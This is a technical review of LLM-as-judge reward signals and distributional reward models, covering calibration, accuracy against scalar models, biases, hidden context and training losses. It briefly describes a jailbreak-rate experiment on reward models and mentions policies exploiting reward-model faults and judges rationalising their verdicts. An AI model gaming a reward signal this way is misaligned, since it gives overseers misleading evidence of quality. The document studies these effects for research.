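A language model's training does not make its probability for the token "7" match the share of people who would give a 7. Judges tend to be overconfident, and the confidence they state in words is usually too high as well, according to work reviewed in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025). That paper proposes training a small linear model on the judge's hidden states to predict how reliable a verdict is without repeated sampling.

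Using a judge's full distribution over scores helps somewhat. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the squared error between predicted preferences and human labels, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities are right. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with several human judgments each, using the mean of GPT-4o's score distribution instead of its most likely score cut the error from 0.145 to 0.097. The error also falls when accuracy improves, so the reduction isn't all due to better calibration.

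Developers can also correct overconfidence afterwards by fitting a curve that maps the judge's probabilities to observed outcomes on labelled pairs. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) did this with panels of judges. Dropping the weaker judges could improve results before the correction, but keeping every judge usually gave better probabilities after it. Cutting the corrected panel to its best five judges raised the error on JudgeBench by 19%. Disagreement from the weaker judges helped identify difficult cases.

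But *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows that correcting the scores in this way doesn't help in best-of-N sampling. A curve that only rises can't change which response scores highest, except where responses were already tied. A judge can also be well calibrated and still judge very poorly. For example, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if it is right half the time. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) came close to this with a model that compares text embeddings. One adjustment brought the model's calibration error down to 0.062 or less on six benchmarks, but its accuracy on pairs never exceeded 59%.

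### Accuracy compared with scalar models

In mid-2025, prompted judges and scalar models scored about the same on RewardBench 2. The table shows some of the leading results Malik and colleagues published then. They tested each judge both by having it choose among the four responses and by having it rate each one separately, and kept the better result.

| Model | Kind | Average | Precise instructions | Math | Focus |
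|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 77.2 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 90.3 |
| Malik and colleagues' own, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 72.3 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 73.4 |

The top four are within the margin of error. The best judges had an advantage in mathematics and, in a couple of cases, in checking precise instructions, where working through the response step by step should help. A stronger model didn't always make a better judge. For example, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7, almost ten points below the cheaper Flash model.

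Skywork-Reward-V2 then put scalar models ahead. In October 2026, Nandakishore ran its 8-billion-parameter version and two prompted Qwen3 judges on the same items. The RewardBench 2 scores exclude the ties domain.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, judge | 77.8 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, judge | 86.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar | 97.6 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 76.4 |

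The scalar model beats both generative judges by a wide margin in every comparison, even though one judge is four times its size. However, the judges were limited to 64 output tokens, which is too few for real reasoning, and neither was trained as a judge.

Trained judges do better but still fall short of Skywork-Reward-V2. These are published scores for judges that reason or write rubrics:

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
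|---|---|---|
| CDRRM, 14B | 92.8 | 87.6 |
| RM-R1, Qwen 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 8B | 86.1 | 76.1 |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 8B | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| J1, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 86.0 | 72.7 |

The main results tables for CDRRM, RIGHTDIFF and Chen, Zhao and colleagues' judge leave out Skywork-Reward-V2. RIGHTDIFF's claim to surpass all open-source reward models is wrong, because Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model had scored 92.8 on RM-Bench more than a year earlier.

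Comparisons with proprietary judges are less complete. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports RewardBench 2 scores of 83.4 for GPT-5 and 80.7 for INF-ORM. INF-ORM's official score is 76.5, so the paper must have run the benchmark differently, and its GPT-5 score can't be compared directly with official scores. But GPT-5 leads INF-ORM by 2.7 points in the paper, while Skywork-Reward-V2 leads INF-ORM by 7.6 points in the official scores, which suggests that Skywork's model would also beat GPT-5. The strongest rival is Weng and colleagues' checklist system, which scores about the same as the standard Skywork model.

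In late 2026, the best scalar model matches or beats every judge with a comparable published score. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. If allowed to reason at length, one of them may well outscore the best scalar model, especially on mathematics and code.

None of this shows that a scalar output is better in itself, because Skywork's model was also trained on 26 million carefully filtered preference pairs. According to the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, generative reward models usually outperform scalar ones with the same base model in some reasoning tasks, particularly when choosing among sampled answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that generative judges also gain more from size than scalar models do. Its judge averages 64.8 across seven benchmarks with 7 billion parameters and 73.0 with 32 billion, while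 the best scalar models in its table average 68.7 with 8 billion and 71.8 with 70 billion. But those two scalar models come from different developers and had different training data, so this is weak evidence about scaling.

### Cost

A scalar model reads the prompt and response once, while a judge also generates an evaluation one token at a time, often hundreds of tokens long. Judging a pair of responses in both orders doubles the compute, and taking 16 votes multiplies it by 16. This is why judges took over a hundred times as long as a scalar model in the RLBFF comparison. The extra time matters most in policy training, which needs a reward for every sampled response.

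One way to avoid running the judge on every case is to use it only to train a faster model. *Z-Reward* (2026), a reward model for generated images, trains such a model to directly predict the score distributions that a reasoning judge produces. Another way is to send only uncertain cases to the judge.

### Position, length and self-preference

A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first. When Nandakishore swapped the order, the Qwen3 8B judge changed its decision on 21.9% of items, compared with 0.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores each response separately. Averaging over both orders removes the position bias, but it doesn't produce a useful verdict on the items where the decision changed.

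The same judge favours long responses. The longer response was correct in 42 to 47% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark, but the judge picked it 56% of the time, compared with 48% for Skywork's model. Where the shorter response was correct, the judge wrongly picked the longer one in 34% of pairs, while Skywork's model did so in 8%. Part of that difference arises because the judge makes more mistakes of every kind. The judge's figures come from one small model without reasoning, and stronger judges probably do better.

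Judges may also favour their own writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023), which popularised the method, reported that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The study had too little data to conclude that the bias was real. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. It would be most harmful when a judge trains a policy from its own model family, since the policy could raise its reward by becoming more typical of the family.

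### Right verdicts from wrong critiques

A generative judge gives written reasons for its verdict, but it can easily be right for a bad reason because a pairwise verdict has only two possible values. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example in which a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly picked the first answer because of its structure, and stated that both were factually correct. A human critic chose the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

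The paper compared judges' critiques with the human-written feedback in the HelpSteer3 dataset. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made the comparisons, and it agreed with hand labels on 45 of 49 test cases. However, a critique that makes a different point from the human feedback could still be sound.

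Lucky guesses could explain many of the correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response on 82% of HelpSteer3 pairs. If all its errors came from guessing at random between the two responses, it would also have guessed right on about another 18% of pairs. Lucky guesses would then make up about 22% of its correct verdicts, close to the 26% that had flawed critiques.

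Rewarding a generative judge only for its verdict can make its reasons worse. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge this way with reinforcement learning, its verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%. But its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the judge was increasingly fitting its reasons to its conclusion. To prevent this, they trained a separate model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the verdict, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model. Together with guidance from reference rubrics, this raised verdict accuracy to 76.7% and criterion accuracy to 65.8%.

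Better critiques also seem to produce better policies. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained one policy with its critique-supervised judge and another with a judge trained on verdicts alone. The first policy won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four language-model graders. Its responses were also shorter.

### Reasoning judges as a training signal

A judge that reasons can be more accurate without being a better source of rewards. Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of Qwen3 judge on creative writing. They trained one with GRPO to reason before its verdict, and the other with supervised fine-tuning to answer with only a letter. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out story pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

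The researchers then trained policies with both kinds of judge using online DPO, and rated the policies' stories with the 32-billion-parameter judge. In seven of eight matched settings, the judge that gave only a letter produced the better policy. The gap between the policies at their peaks averaged 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of direct comparisons. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

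There are good reasons to doubt that this holds generally. Like the winning judges, the judge that rated the policies gave only a letter, and it came from the same model family, so it may have shared their preferences. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, so reasoning may not have caused the difference in results. A different Qwen3 model preferred the stories from the letter-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to even. In one setting, 94% of that side's highest-rated stories began with the same line.

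## What a distribution over rewards can represent

Suppose five people rate two responses on a scale from 0 to 4. The first response gets 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the second gets 2.4 from all five. A scalar model trained on average ratings gives both a reward of 2.4.

The scalar also loses information about comparisons. Suppose everyone gives a rival response a 3. Three of the five people would choose the divisive response over the rival, but nobody would choose the middling one. A model that gives both responses a reward of 2.4 can't predict this difference.

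A distributional model could give the divisive response a 60% chance of a reward of 4 and a 40% chance of 0. But papers use "reward distribution" for three different things, and how to use those probabilities depends on which one they describe.

### Disagreement, noise and ignorance

- Disagreement between people: three people like the response and two don't, and each would give the same rating again tomorrow.
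- Noise in one person's ratings: the same annotator gives a 4 on three occasions and a 0 on two, depending on mood or attention.
- The model's ignorance: everyone would agree about the response, but the model has seen too little similar data to know whether they would give it a 4 or a 0.

If people disagree, the developer could personalise the answers or have the chatbot ask what the user wants. If the ratings are noisy, there is no group to personalise for, and averaging several ratings is the right fix. If the reward model hasn't learned enough to predict the ratings, it needs more labels.

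Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean to guard against epistemic uncertainty would cut the reward from 2.4 to about 0.4 in all three cases, including the one where most people love the response.

Disagreement is common in real preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. For example, they split between a 356-word and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The researchers read samples of these pairs and concluded that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2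 sample. Some of the disagreement may still be noise, because reading the pairs can't show whether an annotator would make the same choice again.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) is the best-known attempt to learn a reward distribution from preference pairs. It starts from hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, and random lapses. Hidden context therefore covers both disagreement and noise. It does not cover the model's ignorance, because the spread caused by hidden context would remain even with unlimited data.

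Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If reading about it lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%, including the information raises average utility by 3.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that include it.

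With more than two responses, the outcome depends on the Borda count, which is a response's average probability of winning against the alternatives:

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts, given unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any response any reward. This holds because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, ignoring a small regularisation term. Predicted wins rise with reward, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher reward.

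*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of users and summaries of three lengths. The last column assumes that people always choose the summary with higher utility, and choose either with equal probability when the utilities are tied.

| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average utility | Comparisons won |
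|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but wins the most comparisons, so it gets the highest reward. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model instead, the medium summary's lead shrinks to 50.3% against 49.8%. Under this model, people choose more consistently when they care more, so their choices give some information about how strongly they feel.

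The Borda count also depends on which alternatives people see. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and varied how often each answer option appeared in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

Average utility is not necessarily the better target. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of a few fanatical users. The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone.

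### Two ways to output a distribution

Distributional Preference Learning (DPL) replaces the single reward with a distribution intended to show how much hidden context matters for each response. The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which define a normal distribution. It predicts:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability much as the sigmoid does. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the formula in 1927 as Case III of his model of choice.

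The categorical version assigns probabilities to evenly spaced reward values. To predict whether an annotator will prefer response A to response B, it adds up the probability of every combination in which A's value is higher, counting ties as half. If A has a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 0, and B is certain to get 2, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 60%. This version can represent a split between two groups of annotators because it can have more than one peak, unlike a normal distribution. Both versions are trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the annotator's choice.

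Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on made-up data in which each response was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equalled the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either double the number or zero, with equal probability. Both versions of DPL correctly predicted a wide spread of utilities only for responses of 0.8 or more.

### The jailbreak experiment

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations from Anthropic. Annotators compared responses on helpfulness in half of the comparisons and on harmlessness in the other half. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion applied, so the criterion was hidden context.

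The researchers then paired a safe response with a harmful one for each of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. The researchers also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The risk-averse rows use the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean reward. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

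| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Scalar | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

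The risk-averse categorical model roughly halved the scalar model's jailbreak rate but lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. The improvement comes entirely from using the lower end of the distribution, since both DPL models did worse than the scalar model when scored by their means. This is a good result for a model trained without being given the instruction each annotator followed. However, the experiment only tested how reward models score fixed responses and did not train a policy. It also used a large, known conflict between two sets of instructions, which should be easier to detect than ordinary differences in taste.

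Siththaranjan and colleagues also estimated what share of the variation in reward came from hidden context. It rose when they combined the datasets, as it should:

| Training data | Mean-and-variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 11% | 37% |
| Harmless | 23% | 47% |
| Both | 47% | 59% |

On the same helpfulness data, however, the categorical model's estimate of the variation due to hidden context is more than three times the other version's. The size of the spread evidently depends on the form of the distribution as well as on the labels.

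### Why one pair can't reveal a spread

Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and people's rewards for each response vary independently around a mean, following a normal distribution. A standard approximation gives the share who prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + (π/8)(s_A² + s_B²)) )

If the mean margin is 2 and each response's reward has a standard deviation of 2, the variances sum to 8. The square root is then √(1 + π), or 2.04, and the predicted probability is σ(0.98), or 0.73. A margin of about 1 with no spread also gives 0.73. We couldn't distinguish the two cases by collecting more labels for this pair, because they would only measure the 0.73 more precisely.

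Doubling every mean and every standard deviation in DPL's mean-and-variance formula also leaves all its predictions unchanged, so comparisons can at best show how large one spread is relative to another.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a more general result that doesn't assume any particular distribution. If each label comes from an anonymous annotator who has to choose one of the two responses, the labels for a pair reveal only the average preference. A 50–50 split could mean that two camps firmly disagree, that everyone chooses at random, or that nobody has a preference. They recommend personalising when camps disagree, averaging out the noise when choices are random, and asking for more information or abstaining when nobody has a preference.

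### Many comparisons for each response

Comparing a response with several opponents can reveal a spread in its ratings that a single pairing can't. The divisive response from the start of this section wins 60% of comparisons against an opponent that everyone rates 1, and also 60% against one that everyone rates 3. The middling response always beats the first opponent and loses to the second. A win rate that barely changes as the opponent improves is therefore a sign of a wide spread.

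For five responses, the mean-and-variance model has five means and five standard deviations. Two of these ten numbers only set the zero point and the scale, which leaves eight unknowns. Five responses form ten pairs, each with its own win rate, so there are more win rates than unknowns.

This works only if the model's assumptions hold. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005) explain in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data* that choices directly reflect only the differences between responses. If two answers open with the same joke and half the annotators hate it, people will disagree about how good each answer is, but comparing the two won't reveal that disagreement. DPL's assumption that the rewards for different responses vary independently rules out this shared variation. Tsai (2000) notes in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models* that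 researchers have long known that Case III descriptions of paired-comparison data are not unique.

Preference datasets also rarely contain many comparisons of the same response. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, so each appears in a single pair. A reward model therefore has to learn the spread from similar responses to other prompts. This was possible in the jailbreak experiment because the same conflict appeared throughout the dataset.

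The way developers build preference pairs can remove all evidence of a spread in rewards. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from a "good" and a "bad" source, scalar rewards fit the preference probabilities perfectly, so a distributional model cannot fit them better.

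### Repeated labels from the same person

A flat win rate still doesn't separate disagreement from noise, because annotators who choose at random also produce one. Asking the same person twice does. Saravanan and colleagues show that the lasting disagreement τ is twice the gap between two rates:

τ = 2 · (how often two people disagree − how often one person contradicts themselves)

Suppose 60% of labels favour A. Two people will give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If their preferences are stable, nobody contradicts themselves and τ is 0.96. If everyone answers at random with a 60% chance of choosing A, one person asked twice also gives different answers 48% of the time, and τ is zero. The formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's preferences. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which would make random answers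 look like stable preferences. Detecting a lack of preference also requires letting annotators abstain.

Measuring this separately for every pair would be expensive. The simulations by Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of labels and 64 labels with an option to abstain. HelpSteer2 has only three to five annotators per pair. In practice, a developer would have to collect repeated labels for a small subset of pairs and train a model to generalise from them.

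Shirali and colleagues prove that most practical methods can't estimate the variance of the reward margin from anonymous labels, but that linking just two labels from the same person makes an approximate estimate possible. They get this estimate by training a model to predict how often the same person prefers the second response in both of two comparisons. If half the users have a margin of 1 and half have a margin of −1, the true variance is 1 and their formula gives 0.85.

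Collecting several comparisons from each user also helps recover average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst-case loss when each user gives only one. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person choosing between responses at the two extremes picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Then for any training method, there is some population in which the best response has about 2.5 times the average utility of what the method delivers. The gap may be much smaller in real populations.

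Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, find that the number of repeated comparisons needed per user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking must detect. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. The result assumes that developers know how noisy each person's choices are. Existing data still falls short. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

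### Ratings and graded labels

Ratings of one response by several people show the spread directly, without comparisons. Graded comparisons, in which annotators say whether a response is slightly or much better, also add information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of label with reward models built on Llama 3 8B. The table gives each model's accuracy and its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) for detecting pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed.

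| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| DPL, mean-and-variance | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating distribution | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Detection improved with richer labels, but even the best result was modest. The graded model also allowed for correlation between the two responses and used a different loss, so the labels may not explain all of its advantage. DPL matched a scalar model in the original experiments, so its suspiciously low accuracy here may mean that this version trained badly.

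Ratings help a model learn how much people disagree only if the dataset keeps each person's rating. The original release of HelpSteer2 contained only aggregated ratings and left out samples with high disagreement. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains on attribute ratings and describes the predicted spread as aleatoric. But if a dataset has only one aggregated rating per response, the spread a model learns will reflect differences between similar responses more than disagreement about any one of them.

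### Annotator identities and groups

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can train a reward model for each group and average the results. Shirali and colleagues tested the value of this information with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text, respectively. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A model trained only on labels that all three groups agreed on reached 93.9%.

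Other methods try to discover the groups from the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes algorithms that alternate between guessing each annotator's type and training a policy for each type. Some theory supports finding groups without annotator identities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that data from a mixture of two Bradley-Terry populations almost always determines both populations' rewards. The proof holds only for exactly two groups that each fit the Bradley-Terry model, while the impossibility results allow for a much wider range of populations.

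Separate distributions for each response also don't record who gave which rating, so they can't show whether individual people prefer one response to another. Suppose four people rate response A at 4, 4, 0 and 0. If each person gives response B the same rating as A, nobody prefers one to the other. If they instead rate B at 0, 0, 4 and 4, everyone has a strong preference, and personalisation could give each person a response they rate 4. A and B have the same distribution of ratings in both cases.

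*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a distribution over whole reward functions, each of which represents one consistent viewpoint across all responses. The functions are trained to favour a response in the same proportion as annotators do, without using annotator identities or predefined groups. But if annotators split 60–40 purely by chance, reward functions that split 60–40 would match the data just as well, and the noise would look like two distinct viewpoints.

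## How distributional reward models are built and trained

A distributional reward model usually has a similar backbone to a scalar one. The developer replaces the single-output layer with one that outputs a distribution, for example as a mean and a standard deviation, and changes the loss to match. Some designs learn from ratings of single responses and others from preference pairs, and the type of data limits what the spread of the distribution can mean. To rank responses, each design has to reduce its distribution to one number.

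### A mean and a spread from ratings

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents URM, which predicts the five attribute ratings in HelpSteer2. For each attribute, the output layer maps the last token's hidden state to a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s. Predicting the logarithm ensures that s is positive.

They train URM in one of two ways. Maximum likelihood raises the probability that the predicted normal distribution gives to the actual rating R. Apart from a constant, the loss for one attribute is:

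loss = (R − μ)² / (2s²) + log s

The first term penalises a narrow spread around a wrong mean, and the second penalises a wide spread. If the rating is 4 and the predicted mean is 3, the loss is 1.31 when the spread s is 0.5, 0.50 when s is 1, and 0.82 when s is 2. The best s equals the size of the error, or the typical size of the error over many similar responses. So the predicted spread is wide wherever the predicted mean is far from the ratings. That could be because raters disagree or because the model can't predict ratings well for that kind of response. Lou and colleagues treat the spread as aleatoric, but the loss doesn't separate the two causes.

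The other training method draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. Averaged over many draws, this loss is (R − μ)² + s². Any spread increases the loss, so training shrinks s towards zero. The researchers therefore use maximum likelihood whenever they need an uncertainty estimate.

To rank responses, URM takes a weighted sum of their attribute scores. One version uses fixed weights, and another uses a gating network like ArmoRM's. The paper describes these scores as random draws, so the order of the same two responses can change between runs. Using the means instead would prevent this.

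URM calculates overall uncertainty by adding up the attribute variances. This sum differs from the reward's variance because it ignores the attributes' weights, so a wide spread in verbosity counts as much as an equally wide spread in helpfulness. URM also assumes that the attributes vary independently. If a reward averages two attributes that each have a standard deviation of 1, its standard deviation is 0.71 when they are independent but 1 when they always rise and fall together.

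To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three URMs with different random seeds and call the ensemble URME. Their main measure is the largest gap between any two members' rewards. If the members score a response at 2.1, 2.4 and 3.6, the gap is 1.5.

A second measure is the size of the predicted variances from the ensemble member whose variances are largest. Lou and colleagues present it as covering both kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't include disagreement between the means. If three URMs predicted very narrow spreads around 1, 2 and 3, this measure would still be close to zero. To capture both kinds, a developer has to add the variance of the means to the average of the members' variances.

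### A mean and a spread from preference pairs

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* presents PURM, which needs only preference pairs. It also outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation. To predict a preference, it averages the sigmoid over all the margins that the two reward distributions allow:

P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B²

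The average has no simple exact formula, so training estimates it from random draws of z. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability PURM gives the annotator's choice. Distributional Preference Learning uses a similar formula but uses the spread to model all the randomness in people's choices, whereas PURM keeps the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model and adds the spread to it.

This loss shrinks the spread on pairs the model ranks correctly and widens it on pairs it ranks incorrectly. The table shows why, using two equally likely margins instead of a normal distribution.

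| Mean margin | Possible margins | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 or 4 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| −2 | Always −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| −2 | −4 or 0 | 0.26 | 1.35 |

When the model is right, the sigmoid is close to 1. A margin of 4 instead of 2 raises the probability by only 0.10, while a margin of 0 lowers it by 0.38. Spread therefore increases the loss, so training narrows the spread. When the model is wrong, the sigmoid is close to 0 and the probability can rise more than it can fall, so training widens the spread.

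The paper compares this to a person becoming more confident after being right and less confident after being wrong. But real datasets contain conflicting labels for similar pairs, so both effects operate at once. If 75% of annotators prefer A, their labels push the spread down and the other 25% push it up. The two effects cancel when the predicted probability reaches 75%, whichever combination of margin and spread produces it. The spread grows while the model is overconfident about that type of pair and shrinks while it is underconfident.

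An even split among annotators is the worst case for learning the spread. If the mean margin is zero, the predicted probability is 50% whatever the spread, because draws above and below zero balance out. The loss then has no effect on the spread, even though this is where a developer would most want to know whether people hold strong opposing views.

PURM ranks responses by their means. Its uncertainty measure is not s but the overlap between one response's reward distribution and those of many other responses. The overlap between two distributions is their Bhattacharyya coefficient:

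overlap = √( 2·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

It is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. According to the paper, a wide distribution can still have a clear rank if it lies far from all the others.

However, measuring uncertainty by overlap makes unusual rewards look certain. Suppose the reward distributions of most responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical response overlaps with them completely, so it gets the highest possible uncertainty. A response with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 has an overlap of only 0.15, so it counts as much more certain despite its wider spread. A policy that exploits a fault in the reward model may well produce responses with rewards like that. The other responses also mostly answer different prompts, and Bradley-Terry rewards contain an arbitrary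 constant for each prompt, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the paper reports that penalising overlap worked better in policy training than penalising s.

### Quantiles of attribute ratings

A normal distribution can't represent the divisive response from earlier, which 60% of people rate 4 and 40% rate 0. Quantile regression avoids choosing a shape in advance. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings do not exceed. To predict the quantile at level τ, training compares the prediction q with each rating R:

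- If R is above q, the loss is τ · (R − q).
- If R is below q, the loss is (1 − τ) · (q − R).

At τ = 0.9, underestimating a rating by 1 gives a loss of 0.9, and overestimating it by 1 gives a loss of 0.1. Raising the prediction slightly therefore reduces the loss on each rating above it by nine times as much as it increases the loss on each rating below it. These changes cancel out when nine ratings lie below the prediction for every one above, so the best prediction is the 0.9 quantile. At τ = 0.5, underestimates and overestimates of the same size give the same loss, and the best prediction is the median.

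For the divisive response, every quantile below 0.4 is 0 and every quantile above 0.4 is 4, so the quantiles preserve both groups.

Dorka's Quantile Reward Model (QRM) follows ArmoRM's two-stage recipe, with a frozen backbone and 19 rated attributes, but predicts 19 quantiles of each attribute, from 0.05 to 0.95, instead of one number. Each quantile of each attribute has its own linear model on the hidden state, for a total of 361. As in ArmoRM, these models take little compute to train because the backbone is frozen. The training data included at most 60,000 responses per attribute. Because the quantiles are fitted separately, a response's predicted 0.90 quantile can fall below its predicted 0.85 quantile.

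The ratings limit what these quantiles can represent. UltraFeedback, the largest of the eight rating datasets, contains ratings from a language model, so their spread doesn't measure disagreement between people. The quantiles can also miss rare failures on the yes-or-no safety attribute, where safe is 1 and unsafe is 0. If 3% of similar responses are unsafe, all 19 quantiles should equal 1, because the lowest is the 5th percentile. Even a perfect fit would hide the 3% risk, whereas the average would be 0.97.

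### Why a weighted sum of quantiles is not a mixture

QRM then combines the attributes using weights g from a gating network like ArmoRM's. At each level τ, it adds up the weighted quantiles:

Q(τ) = g₁·Q₁(τ) + g₂·Q₂(τ) + … + g₁₉·Q₁₉(τ)

The mean of the combined quantiles is the reward that QRM uses for ranking and for training the gating network.

QRM's weighted sum of quantiles is not a mixture, although Dorka calls it one and argues that it can represent conflicting preferences as separate peaks. Suppose a response is certain to score 0 for safety and 4 for helpfulness, and the two attributes have equal weights. Every combined quantile is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so QRM predicts a reward of 2 with no spread. A mixture would give a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 4.

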